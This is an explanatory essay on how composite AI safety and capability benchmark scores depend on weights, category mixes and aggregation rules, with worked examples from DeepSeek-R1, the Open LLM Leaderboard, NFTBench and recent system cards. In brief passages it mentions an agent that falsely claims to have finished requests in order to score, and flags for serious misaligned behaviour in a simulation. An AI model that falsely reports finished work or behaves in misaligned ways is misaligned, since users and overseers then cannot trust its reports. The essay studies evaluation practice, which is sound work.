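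Well-documented examples of safety gains that come from a few categories are hard to find, because documenting them requires results for each category before and after the change. The closest example is in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's paper on its reasoning model of the same name. It reports the effect of a filter that searches conversations for risky keywords, sends any matches to a second model for review, and can withdraw the answer. With the filter, DeepSeek-R1's average score on six safety benchmarks rises from 85.9 to 95.0.

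| System | HarmBench | Average of the other five | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 with filter | 89.3 | 96.1 | 95.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 83.3 | 96.8 | 94.6 |
| o1 | 84.0 | 95.6 | 93.6 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 | 96.1 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 without filter | 35.0 | 96.1 | 85.9 |

The whole gain comes from HarmBench, where the score rises by 54.3 points. A sixth of that is 9.05, which matches the change in the six-benchmark average. However, only HarmBench has separate results for the two versions. Both averages use the same scores for the other five benchmarks, so the table can't show whether the filter helped or hurt on those.

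DeepSeek took four of those five scores from the leaderboard that Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues introduced in *HELM Safety*. Kaiyom and colleagues considered HarmBench the leaderboard's hardest benchmark, and here too it largely determines the ranking. It moves DeepSeek-R1 from last place in the table to first, although its stated weight is one sixth.

The DeepSeek paper attributes the low HarmBench score to intellectual property questions, such as requests for song lyrics. But if copyright makes up a quarter of the items, as in the standard set, those items can account for at most 25 of the 54.3 points, and at least 29 must come from other kinds of request. The paper doesn't break down the HarmBench result.

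DeepSeek's own test, with 1,120 questions in Chinese and English, does have results for each group with and without the filter. The published percentages also reveal the size of each group:

| Group | Questions | Unsafe without filter (%) | Unsafe with filter (%) | Fewer unsafe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 320 | 19.7 | 9.1 | 34 |
| Illegal behaviour | 440 | 28.9 | 6.6 | 98 |
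| Harmful behaviour | 200 | 32.5 | 13.0 | 39 |
| Ethical issues | 160 | 16.9 | 6.9 | 16 |
| Overall | 1,120 | 25.2 | 8.5 | 187 |

Questions about illegal behaviour make up 39 percent of the total and account for 52 percent of the improvement, but the rate of unsafe responses fell by more than half in every group. On this evidence, the filter's benefit is broad, even though the gain in the six-benchmark average comes entirely from HarmBench.

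Refusals rose from 5.6 to 27.3 percent of all responses. DeepSeek prefers safe answers with suitable warnings to refusals, but the share of such answers fell from 69.2 to 64.2 percent. Under jailbreak attacks, the filter cut unsafe responses from 85.9 to 4.3 percent and raised refusals from 1.9 to 87.3 percent. Refusing is often the right response to these questions, but the results don't show how often the filter blocks harmless requests. XSTest, one of the six benchmarks, includes such requests, but DeepSeek-R1 has only one score on it.

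The filter is also separate from the model. Anyone who downloads DeepSeek-R1's weights and runs them without a similar filter gets the system that scored 35.0 on HarmBench, so the 95.0 average doesn't apply to it.

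## Testing the conclusion under other weights and tasks

DeepSeek's filter raised the HarmBench score by 54.3 points. If the other five benchmarks didn't change, the gain in the composite is 54.3 times the weight of HarmBench. That is 9 points if HarmBench has a sixth of the total weight, 27 if it has half, and less than 3 if it has a twentieth. No choice of weights makes the gain negative, so a critic of equal weighting can dispute only its size. Many conclusions are less robust, and checking them takes only the scores for each task and a few lines of code.

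### How to run the tests

1. Write the conclusion as a statement that is true or false under any given weights, such as "the new version scores higher than the old one" or "model A ranks first".
2. List the weightings that a reasonable critic might choose. For most suites, these include the pooled average, the category average and a set of importance weights from someone outside the company.
3. Recompute the composite under each weighting and note whether the statement still holds.
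4. Draw several thousand sets of random weights and count how often the statement fails.
5. Remove each task, each family of related tasks and each benchmark in turn, then remove similar ones together, since two tasks can share a gain.
6. Report the counts, and name the weights or removals that changed the answer.

For a weighted average, some algebra can replace much of this. In the invented suite, the update changes the composite by

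$$20\,w_{\text{harassment}}-2\,w_{\text{drugs}}-10\,w_{\text{weapons}}$$

The score therefore rises whenever the harassment weight is more than half the weapons weight plus a tenth of the drugs weight.

To draw random weights, an evaluator can give each category a random number from an exponential distribution and divide each number by their total. This makes every possible set of weights equally likely. The update raises the composite in 61 percent of such draws. This share is not the probability that the model became safer, because many draws use weights that nobody would defend, such as 80 percent on fraud. Random draws are most informative when the evaluator first limits them to weights that somebody might propose. If everyone involved agrees that weapons should count at least as much as harassment, for example, the evaluator can discard the draws that break this rule, and the share falls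 to 24 percent.

### Random weights on the Open LLM Leaderboard

In *BenchScope*, Sha and Zhao (2026) ran most of these tests on the second version of Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 4,576 models. The leaderboard averages six benchmarks: IFEval (following instructions), BBH (varied reasoning tasks), MATH, GPQA, MuSR (reasoning about long stories) and MMLU-Pro.

They drew 10,000 sets of weights from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameter α controls how far the weights are from equal. When α is 1, every set of weights is equally likely. Larger values keep the weights closer to one sixth each, and very small values put most of the weight on one or two benchmarks. The middle column gives the standard deviation of each weight, calculated from the distribution's formula.

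| α | Typical distance of a weight from 16.7 percent (points) | Draws with a different leader |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.8 | 12% |
| 5 | 6.7 | 19% |
| 1 | 14.1 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 29.5 | 63% |

Twenty-three different models came first at least once with α at 1. The official leader ranked 441st on MATH, which is still in the top tenth, but hundreds of other models would have been better choices for mathematics.

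Removing MMLU-Pro also changed the leader, even though it looked like the safest benchmark to drop because it ranks the models almost identically to BBH, with a rank correlation of 0.96. About 97 percent of pairs of models kept their order and nine of the top ten stayed in the top ten, but the original leader fell to fourth place and 1,477 models moved by more than 100 places.

Dropping more benchmarks changed the ranking more. The best choice of four benchmarks kept about 97 percent of pairs in order, and the worst kept 88 percent. When Sha and Zhao kept only IFEval, MATH and MuSR, which overlap least, just five of the original top ten remained. They conclude that the choice of benchmarks affects the ranking more than the choice of weights. This is partly because dropping a benchmark sets its weight to zero, a bigger change than most random draws make. But people who run leaderboards add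 and drop whole benchmarks, and reweighting can't test the effect of a benchmark that was never included.

The leader is fragile even though the six benchmarks overlap heavily. Sha and Zhao estimate that the six scores vary in only about 1.7 independent directions, using the formula for the effective number of categories applied to principal components. The lead may be fragile because the overlap is weaker among the best models. When they sorted the models by composite score and examined 500 at a time, the estimate was 1.40 for the upper middle of the table and 2.52 for the strongest group. They suggest that developers train top models in more varied ways. If so, the weights matter most at the top of the table, where readers look most closely.

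A count of leader changes doesn't distinguish losing first place by 0.01 points from losing it by 5, so it would help to also report how far the old leader typically falls behind the new one.

### Changing the mix of subjects

Reweighting whole benchmarks leaves the mix of questions within each one unchanged. *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025) describes BenchHub, a collection of 839,000 questions from 54 benchmarks, with each question labeled by subject and the skill it requires. The paper compares 15 open-weight models on about 33,000 of the English questions. Of the 105 model pairs, 31 (29.5 percent) swap order between the Science questions and the Art & Sports questions. Some of those pairs may have scores close enough to swap by chance.

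Models with nearly equal totals often had different strengths. Among pairs whose overall accuracies were within 5 points, the median overall gap was 1.24 points, but the median of the average gap per subject was 4.70 points. A buyer who treated such models as interchangeable could choose one that was several points less accurate on the subject they needed.

The paper also simulates drawing 1,000 questions with four different mixes of subjects. One mix was random, one was balanced by subject, and two copied the mixes of MixEval and Chatbot Arena, which are both general evaluations. A model's accuracy varied between the mixes by 3.4 points on average and about 5 points at most. Many pairs of models that a leaderboard ranks one above the other differ by less than that.

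An evaluator can build a mix for a particular use instead of defending one general mix. For an English legal chatbot, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* uses only legal questions that need reasoning and a written answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B came first on these, ahead of Qwen3-Next-80B, which had led on the balanced mix. For a guide to traditional Korean arts, the top two models stayed the same, but Mistral Small replaced Qwen3-30B-A3B in third place.

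A model assigned the subject labels and agreed with the reference labels on 87 percent of a validation set. Random labelling errors would make the subjects look more alike, so the true differences between them could be somewhat larger.

### How few tasks can put a model on top

A developer can top an average by improving only a few tasks. Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?*, a paper from May 2026, calculated the smallest number. Let $m$ be the number of tasks and $\Delta$ the deficit, meaning how far the model's average is below the leader's. Sort the largest gains that the model could make on each task from biggest to smallest, $G_{(1)}\ge G_{(2)}\ge\dots$ The answer is the smallest $k$ for which

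$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}G_{(i)}\ \ge\ m\,\Delta$$

Raising the unweighted average of $m$ task scores by $\Delta$ takes $m\Delta$ more points in total, which can come from any of the tasks. A model that trails the leader by 2 points on a 10-task average therefore needs 20 more points to tie. If it gains 12 points on one task and 9 on another, it takes first place by 0.1 points without improving on the other eight. Even a strong model can have room for these gains, since it could start with scores as high as 88 and 91 on the two tasks.

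When the weights are unequal, each gain counts in proportion to its weight, and the weighted gains must add up to $\Delta$. In the pooled average of the invented suite, 4 more points on harassment would close a 2-point deficit, but raising weapons from 80 to a perfect score would add only 1 point.

Gordienko and colleagues were concerned about developers who train a model on a benchmark's own questions, but the same arithmetic applies to honest gains. They applied the formula to 22 models on the 57 subjects of MMLU, and to 4,507 models on the 24 tasks of BBH. They assumed the developer could get a perfect score on any task it trained on and would lose nothing elsewhere, which makes manipulation look easier than it is. Under those assumptions, the median model needed training on 16 subjects to top MMLU and on 13 tasks to top BBH.

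Models near the top need gains on far fewer subjects to rank first. On MMLU, one of the 22 models was already first, and two others could get there with gains on five subjects or fewer. So even if nobody cheated, a narrow lead in an average is weak evidence that a model is broadly better.

### Means, medians and ranks

An evaluator can also change the rule that combines the scores. The median takes the middle task score. Average rank orders the models on each task and averages their places. It gives the same ranking as the mean win rate, the average share of models that a model beats, as long as no scores tie. Pairwise majority prefers whichever of two models does better on more tasks. Gordienko and colleagues compared how many tasks the median model would have to improve under each rule:

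| Rule | MMLU (57 subjects) | BBH (24 tasks) | Can a new entrant reverse two other models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 16 | 13 | No |
| Median | 23 | 12 | No |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 | No |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 | Yes |

Mean win rate is hardest to manipulate because even a huge gain on one task can only raise a model to first place on that task. Its advantage is smaller for models already close to the top. On BBH, 44 models could reach first place overall under the mean with gains on five tasks or fewer, compared with 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority.

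The median does not reflect how extreme the highest and lowest scores are, which is dangerous in a safety test. In the invented suite, the median category score is 90 both before and after the update, and it would still have been 90 if the weapons score had fallen to zero.

The old version has a better average rank than the new one, 1.4 against 1.6. (Tied models share the average of their places.) Like a category-by-category vote, average rank does not reflect the size of each gain or loss.

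Adding other models can reverse this result even if neither version changes. Suppose the company also tests two weak models that score 50 on everything except harassment, where they score 75 and 80. Both rank between the two versions on harassment, so the old version drops from second to fourth there. Its average place becomes 1.8, while the new version stays at 1.6 and is now ahead.

The same thing happens with real models. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by their average place on accuracy, response time and response length. Claude 3 Opus was third. When Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, was added, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Such reversals occurred in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

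In *VOTE'N'RANK*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) measured how often adding a system to a comparison reverses the order of two others. On two older language benchmarks, GLUE and SuperGLUE, they started with two random systems and added the rest one at a time. The order of the original pair never changed with the mean, but with average rank it changed about eight times per run on GLUE, which had 30 systems, and about five times on SuperGLUE, which had 22.

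Pairwise majority avoids this problem but can produce a circle. In *Beyond Arrow*'s example from formal logic, GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length. No ranking agrees with all three results. *Beyond Arrow* searched many combinations of metrics and found a circle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Circles are therefore possible in almost every subject, but because the search was so broad, the result doesn't show that most evaluators would run into one.

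Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result in voting theory, explains why no rule based only on rankings avoids every such problem. With three or more models, no such rule can handle every possible set of rankings and also always produce a consistent order, respect unanimous preferences, keep any one ranking from dictating the result, and compare two models without regard to the others. The theorem doesn't apply to the mean because the mean uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order, but the scores must then be on comparable scales.

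The theorem covers every possible set of rankings, but real ones are often more orderly. Majority voting gives a consistent order if, for example, the models can be arranged in a line so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others progressively lower on either side of it. *Beyond Arrow* found this structure in the rankings on all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics it examined (41 percent).

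According to Gordienko and colleagues, Stanford's HELM project first used mean win rate because its tests had different metrics. In 2025, a new HELM leaderboard switched to mean scores because win rates depend on which models are included and are sensitive to tiny differences in score. Evaluators can check the mean against average rank if they fix the list of models in advance. If the two rules disagree, large gains on a few tasks are a likely reason. Rofin and colleagues found that the GLUE leader stayed first under all seven alternatives to the mean, but the SuperGLUE leader lost first place under three of them. The SWE-fficiency ranking changed even more under a different scoring rule.

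### When weights matter little

Sometimes a large change in the weights makes almost no difference to a ranking. *GENEB* (Ledneva, Nuridinov and Kuznetsov, 2026) tested 40 models of DNA sequences on 100 tasks in 13 categories. The largest category has 30 tasks, so it gets 30 percent of the weight in an average over tasks, while each of the two single-task categories gets 1 percent. In an average over categories, every category gets 7.7 percent. Yet the two rankings had a correlation of 0.988, and the top five models were the same in both, although two of them swapped places.

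The ranking held because the models' scores were far apart compared with the effect of the weights. Scores on GENEB run from 0, for guessing, to 1. Changing how the tasks were averaged moved a model's score by a mean of only 0.009, whereas the best model scored 0.605 and one of the weakest 0.298. The largest shift, 0.044, was for Evo-1-131K, a model trained only on the DNA of simple organisms such as bacteria. Specialised models have uneven scores, so their totals depend more on the weights. Despite the stable ranking, the model with the most first places won only 20 of the 100 tasks, and Ledneva and colleagues advise choosing a model by category.

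Weights also matter little when tasks rank models in nearly the same order. Take two tasks with equally spread scores and a correlation of $\rho$ across models. If one evaluator weights them 80 to 20 and another 20 to 80, the correlation between their composites is

$$\frac{0.32+0.68\,\rho}{0.68+0.32\,\rho}$$

For BBH and MMLU-Pro, where $\rho$ is 0.96, the two composites correlate at 0.99, so the evaluators would rank models in nearly the same order. For MATH and MuSR, $\rho$ is about 0.5 across the whole leaderboard, and the composites correlate at 0.79. But among 188 mostly well-known models, Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH and MuSR. The composites would then correlate at −0.24, so the evaluators would tend to rank those models in opposite orders.

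Sha and Zhao also prove that no composite of two tasks with positive weights can correlate above $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with both. For MATH and MuSR in that group, the limit is 0.42, so any such composite would be a poor guide to at least one of them. The correlation between the two tasks differs in sign between the two groups mainly because the full leaderboard includes many more model sizes, and larger models tend to do better on both tasks. A robustness test on all models may therefore be of little use for choosing among a few strong ones.

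If one model is at least as good as another on every part of a test, no weighting can rank it lower. Raghuvanshi, Vedere and Wang (2026), in *StoreBench*, had seven AI models run a simulated online clothing shop. The composite score gives 70 percent of the weight to business results, 20 percent to reliable service and 10 percent to attendance, on which every model scored full marks. Under two other weightings, one with more weight on reliability and one with business results alone, the top four models and the last one kept their places.

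| | Business | Reliability | Official score | Business only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.599 | 0.944 | 0.708 | 0.599 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.614 | 0.852 | 0.700 | 0.614 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.573 | 0.834 | 0.668 | 0.573 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.520 | 0.822 | 0.629 | 0.520 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 0.465 | 0.805 | 0.587 | 0.465 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.552 | 0.440 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.398 | 0.799 | 0.538 | 0.398 |
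| Muse Spark 1.2 | 0.226 | 0.644 | 0.387 | 0.226 |

The component scores support a stronger conclusion than the three weightings do. The top four models are in the same order on business and reliability, each beats the bottom three on both, and Muse Spark 1.2 is last on both. Changing the weights could reverse only Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, which trade places if attendance stays at 10 percent and reliability gets more than about 31 percent of the weight.

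The comparison with people is less secure than the ranking of models. Raghuvanshi and colleagues report that human experts outscored every model, but the experts' lead of 0.008 over DeepSeek-V4-Pro comes entirely from reliability. On business results alone, the experts trail that model by 0.015.

A robustness test covers only the weightings someone chose to try. *NFTBench* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 213 requests involving NFTs, digital tokens that record ownership. Depending on the request, the model should carry it out, report that it is impossible, or ask the user a question. The headline score weights these three kinds of request equally. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.923, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.894 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash scored 0.776.

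These three kept their places under two other weightings. Wang and colleagues also removed 41 groups of related tasks, one at a time. No model moved by more than two places, and only one removal put Claude Opus 5.5 ahead of GPT-6.1 Sol.

But all three weightings give a third of the total to requests that call for a question, and only 13 of the 213 requests do. In the headline score, each of those 13 counts about eight times as much as the average request of any other kind. If all 213 count equally, GPT-6.1 Sol stays first with 202 successes, but Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash tie at 194. Claude Haiku 5.5 falls from fourth place to tenth.

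Wang and colleagues report the tie and have a good reason to prefer their own weights. An agent that always claimed to have finished could succeed on up to 52 percent of the requests in a pooled average, but could score no more than a third under their weights. Someone who rarely gives ambiguous instructions might still prefer the pooled average, under which the large gap between second and third place disappears.

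## Reporting a composite score and judging someone else's

Readers can dispute the NFTBench ranking because Wang and colleagues published how many requests of each kind the test contains. Most composite scores are published with less detail. The information a reader needs fits in one paragraph and a small table.

### What to publish with the score

A report should first state the question that the score is meant to answer. In *Best Practice* (2026), NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, asks evaluators to write down why they are testing and exactly what they mean to measure before they run anything. It also asks them to refer back to this in their report and to measure the parts of a broad ability separately. The choice between a pooled average and a category average also depends on the question.

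Even then, a single percentage may describe the model's performance on one fixed set of prompts or on the wider range of prompts that the set represents. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, warns that common ways of reporting benchmark results can conflate different notions of performance. In the invented suite, the updated model did give five more unsafe responses to the 50 weapons prompts, but it is much less certain whether it would do worse on weapons requests in general.

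The report should then give the weights, who set them and when, and the number of items in each category. For each category, it should also give the results before and after, an error bar, and the category's contribution to the change in the composite score. The text should mention the largest loss even if it could be due to chance, because a small test can't rule out a real loss.

A report should state any missed floor before the composite score or in place of it. Misra and colleagues give no overall score to industrial advice that fails a safety check. They recommend reporting both the first check it failed and every check it failed, since one piece of advice can have several faults. A company with floors for several harms should likewise list every floor its model missed.

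Last comes the result under at least one other weighting, preferably the least flattering one that a reasonable critic might choose. For the invented suite, the whole report could read:

> The updated model gave safe responses to 89.3 percent of 1,000 harmful prompts, up from 80.0 percent, but it missed the company's 85 percent minimum on weapons. The score estimates how often prompts like these get a safe response, and it counts each prompt equally. Because the safety team wrote 500 of the prompts about harassment, that category has half the weight. Harassment added 10.0 points to the score, and drugs and weapons together subtracted 0.7, for a gain of 9.3 points (95 percent interval 6.2 to 12.4). Weapons had the largest loss, from 45 to 40 safe responses out of 50. That drop could be chance, and the company will retest with more prompts. The score rose by 1.6 points (−2.3 to +5.5) when the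 five categories were weighted equally and fell by 2.2 (−8.2 to +3.8) when they were weighted by severity.

| Category | Prompts | Before | After | Change (95 percent interval) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 500 | 70 | 90 | +20 (+15.2 to +24.8) | +10.0 |
| Fraud | 200 | 90 | 90 | 0 (−5.9 to +5.9) | 0 |
| Self-harm | 150 | 90 | 90 | 0 (−6.8 to +6.8) | 0 |
| Drugs | 100 | 90 | 88 | −2 (−10.7 to +6.7) | −0.2 |
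| Weapons | 50 | 90 | 80 | −10 (−23.9 to +3.9) | −0.5 |

These intervals treat the two runs as independent. The company should also add its rate of needless refusals, which this suite doesn't measure.

### What benchmark makers publish

Consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge", according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In *AISafetyBenchExplorer*, Solanke (2026) catalogued 195 safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026 and found that the same name often refers to different calculations. Some composites weight everything equally, and others by subject or difficulty. Some compare models on one criterion first and use the next only to break ties, and some check for cheating before counting a result.

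Three benchmarks in the catalogue report a safety score, but each score measures something different. NESSiE's measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, CASTLE's is an equal-weight measure of safety for a particular user, and MedSafetyBench's is a weighted measure of medical safety. An 80 on one therefore can't be compared with an 80 on another.

Solanke also warns about scores that come from nearly the same procedure. NESSiE reports a safety score, a helpfulness score and a joint score for achieving both, all from the same pairs of test cases. The joint score is useful because a model can't raise it by refusing everything. But a developer who announced gains on all three would be presenting one experiment as three. Solanke wants each benchmark to publish an exact definition of every score, including the judge and the rule for combining results. The catalogue doesn't count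 how often names clash, so the evidence that the problem is widespread consists of examples.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 198 acknowledge uncertainty in some form, typically with a disclaimer. Results usually appear as single figures without intervals. Only 72 benchmarks specify which risks they leave out. Of the 36 that distinguish levels of severity, only 14 give a principled reason for the levels.

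Their case study is AIR 2024, a benchmark that takes its risk categories from 8 government regulations and 16 company policies. Yu and colleagues praise this link to outside rules, which makes it clear whose idea of harm the categories reflect. A judge gives each response 0 for harmful compliance, 0.5 for an ambiguous reply or 1 for a refusal. However, the headline refusal rate counts only the responses that got 1, so an ambiguous reply counts the same as a harmful one. The benchmark's makers also report rates such as 89 percent without an interval. Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact model version, access date, settings, judge and judge's instructions. Changing only the wording of those instructions nearly tripled DeepSeek V3's harmful rate.

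Few published results meet that standard. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For 96.5 percent of model, benchmark and metric combinations, at least one basic setting needed to reproduce the result was missing. For 98.2 percent of model and benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than a 5 percent threshold about half the time.

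Their remedy is to attach a full path to every score: the family of benchmarks, the composite, the benchmark, the subset and the metric. For example, "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" means accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, as published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. A reader could use the same path to trace a composite down to its parts.

### Three system cards

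AI companies publish most of their safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports one overall rate of harmless responses per model, from tests with harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator), Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67 percent of the time (± 0.73), compared with 96.34 percent (± 0.16) for Claude Opus 5. The 1.67-point gap is more than twice the combined margin of error, so it is probably real.

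Anthropic explains that most of the gap comes from requests about illegal substances, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. That is the section's most useful sentence, and many developers would have left it out. But the table has no rates, prompt counts or weights for the 16 areas, so an outsider can't recompute the total or tell how large the problem is. If the areas have equal weight, Fable 5.1's rate on illegal substances must be more than 13 points below Opus 5's. If that area has a fifth of the weight, a difference of just over 4 points would be enough to produce the same gap.

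The comparison also depends on the configuration. On Claude.ai, where Anthropic's system prompt applies, Fable 5.1 scored 99.53 percent and Opus 5 scored 98.54. For longer conversations, Anthropic charts each risk area separately and names three in which the new model did worse than Claude Mythos 5: surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. It warns against comparing scores between risk areas because each has its own marking rules. An average across them would be hard to interpret, so leaving out a composite score is a strength here.

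OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports safety results by category. It identifies the largest gains for users under 18 (eating disorders and age-restricted goods and activities), gives 95 percent intervals for one set of jailbreak tests, and mentions a statistically insignificant loss on hateful content in image tests. Readers need the number of prompts to judge that loss.

OpenAI's choice of prompts is a less visible problem. It built its main tests around cases that its existing models were handling badly, so the older model's score is low by design. A new model that was no safer, but failed on different prompts, would still tend to score higher. OpenAI acknowledges this for the jailbreak tests, where it expected earlier models to score lower because the attacks were designed to break them. Hard prompts are still better than ones that every model passes, but a fair comparison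 would also include prompts chosen without regard to either model's failures.

OpenAI's shorter *Safety overview* (2026) omits almost all of this. It describes Astra as "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios", and its only numerical comparison is that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks. It doesn't give the predecessor's count, so Astra's could be a handful of flags or thousands.

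Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, lists changes by type of test, such as +0.11% for multilingual safety and −0.33% for images. Those rows don't separate harms such as weapons and harassment, so they can't show which harm a change came from. All three companies warn that, because they keep revising their tests, results may differ from those in earlier cards or not be comparable with them. Anyone comparing two models should therefore take both scores from the same card.

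### Objections to publishing results by category

Many readers need a single number. A buyer with an afternoon to choose a chatbot won't work through sixteen rows, and MLCommons publishes an overall AILuminate grade for such readers, alongside its hazard grades. The model report gives both the headline score and the missed floor in its first sentence, so a buyer who reads no further still learns the most important exception.

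Reporting more categories also gives people more to quote selectively. From the invented table, the company could advertise a 20-point gain on harassment while a critic reports that weapons failures have doubled, and both would be right. But a composite reported alone also leaves out results, and readers can't check which ones. When the published contributions add up to the total, anyone can see what a quotation omits. A company can also adopt a rule never to quote its largest gain without its largest loss.

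Noise is a more serious difficulty. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right. The 95 percent interval runs from 74 to 89 percent, so a rival that scores 87 may not be better. By the same method, 40 safe responses out of 50 give an interval from 67 to 89 percent. MLCommons held back each system's hazard results because of noise, but hiding a noisy category doesn't remove its noise from the composite, which may give that category a lot of weight. It is better to publish the counts with the interval, or to merge small categories under a rule set before the test.

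Detailed results can also help attackers. ISED advises evaluators not to publish test questions about making weapons, or working jailbreak methods, and to describe instead how they built and checked the test. Governments and other trusted bodies can receive more, and developers may need the full findings to fix the faults. From a bare rate of 80 percent on weapons, an attacker learns that the model is weak there but not how to exploit it. A table of weapons results by type of attack would help an attacker much more, and a company could reasonably keep that table private.

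The remaining worry is that developers will tune their models to the test. Category rates show where points are easiest to gain, but a developer who runs the test already has them, so hiding them from the public doesn't prevent tuning. Keeping the prompts secret helps more. ISED points out that developers can use published questions to generate similar ones for training, so evaluators would have to withhold a large share of a test to reduce the risk substantially. The size of that share is still under debate.

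### Fixing the weights or releasing the items

An evaluator can fix the weights and categories before the test or release the result on every item afterwards. Fixing them in advance prevents anyone from choosing the weights that make the results look best. It takes almost no effort and reveals no prompts, but outsiders need a dated public record to confirm it was done.

The categories also need to stay fixed, because splitting one changes the weights. The same problem affects *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many benchmarks on one scale. It uses each benchmark's average because item-level results are unavailable for many of them.

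*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that publishing item-level results should become the norm. Every test already produces them, but evaluators routinely discard them after computing the total. With these results, outsiders can audit a finding, try other weights, regroup the items and run paired tests. But a company could still choose its headline score after seeing the results, and critics could search thousands of items for an embarrassing subset.

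It is best to choose the weighting in advance and also report results by category or item, but reporting the separate results guards better against being misled by the composite. If the invented company had committed to the pooled average a year in advance, it would still have announced a gain of 9.3 points. Only the results by category or item show that the gain came from the harassment category.

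For dangerous subjects, a company could release a file with one row per prompt that gives its category, its group of related prompts, and whether each version passed, but not the prompt or the responses. Outsiders could then recompute every average in the model report, with or without any category, and test whether the weapons loss is due to chance. They still couldn't check whether the judge marked the responses correctly, so a trusted body would have to inspect a sample.

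### Checking a published table

A reader who has only a published table can check a claimed improvement in this order:

1. Make sure that both versions answered the same prompts, under the same settings and the same judge, and look for how the evaluator chose the prompts. Without this information, the reader can't credit the change to the model.
2. Look for results by category. A reader who has only the total can conclude that it rose on this test, but not whether the gain was broad.
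3. Try to recompute the total. In the invented table, the category rates average 86.0 before and 87.6 after, so a headline of 80.0 and 89.3 shows that some categories count for more. Without weights or item counts, the reader can't calculate contributions, and knows only that the change in a weighted average lies somewhere between the worst category's −10 and the best one's +20.
4. Remove the largest contributor and recompute, then try equal weights and one set based on severity. If the table lacks the figures for this, the reader can't rule out that the conclusion depends on one category or one choice of weights.
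5. Convert the largest loss into a number of responses. Without item counts or error bars, a 10-point fall could be five responses or five hundred, and the reader can't tell whether it is likely to be chance.
6. Look for the rate of needless refusals. If it is missing, the model may have become stricter with everyone rather than better at recognising harm.

A developer with a narrow gain can still make a strong, true claim. The invented company could write: "The update cut unsafe responses to our harassment prompts from 150 to 50 out of 500. We found no clear improvement in the other four categories, and the model is now below our floor on weapons." "Our overall safety score rose by 9.3 points" is also accurate, but many readers will take "overall" to mean that most categories improved. "Up to 20 points safer" is worse because it presents the best category as typical.

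The claim should also be limited to what was tested. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its deliberately difficult prompts don't represent ordinary use. Yu and colleagues calculate that, after accounting for how common harmful situations are, systems with similar benchmark scores can differ about tenfold in the risk they imply in use. The company can therefore say that its model gave a third as many unsafe responses to these harassment prompts, but not that its users will see a third as much harassment.
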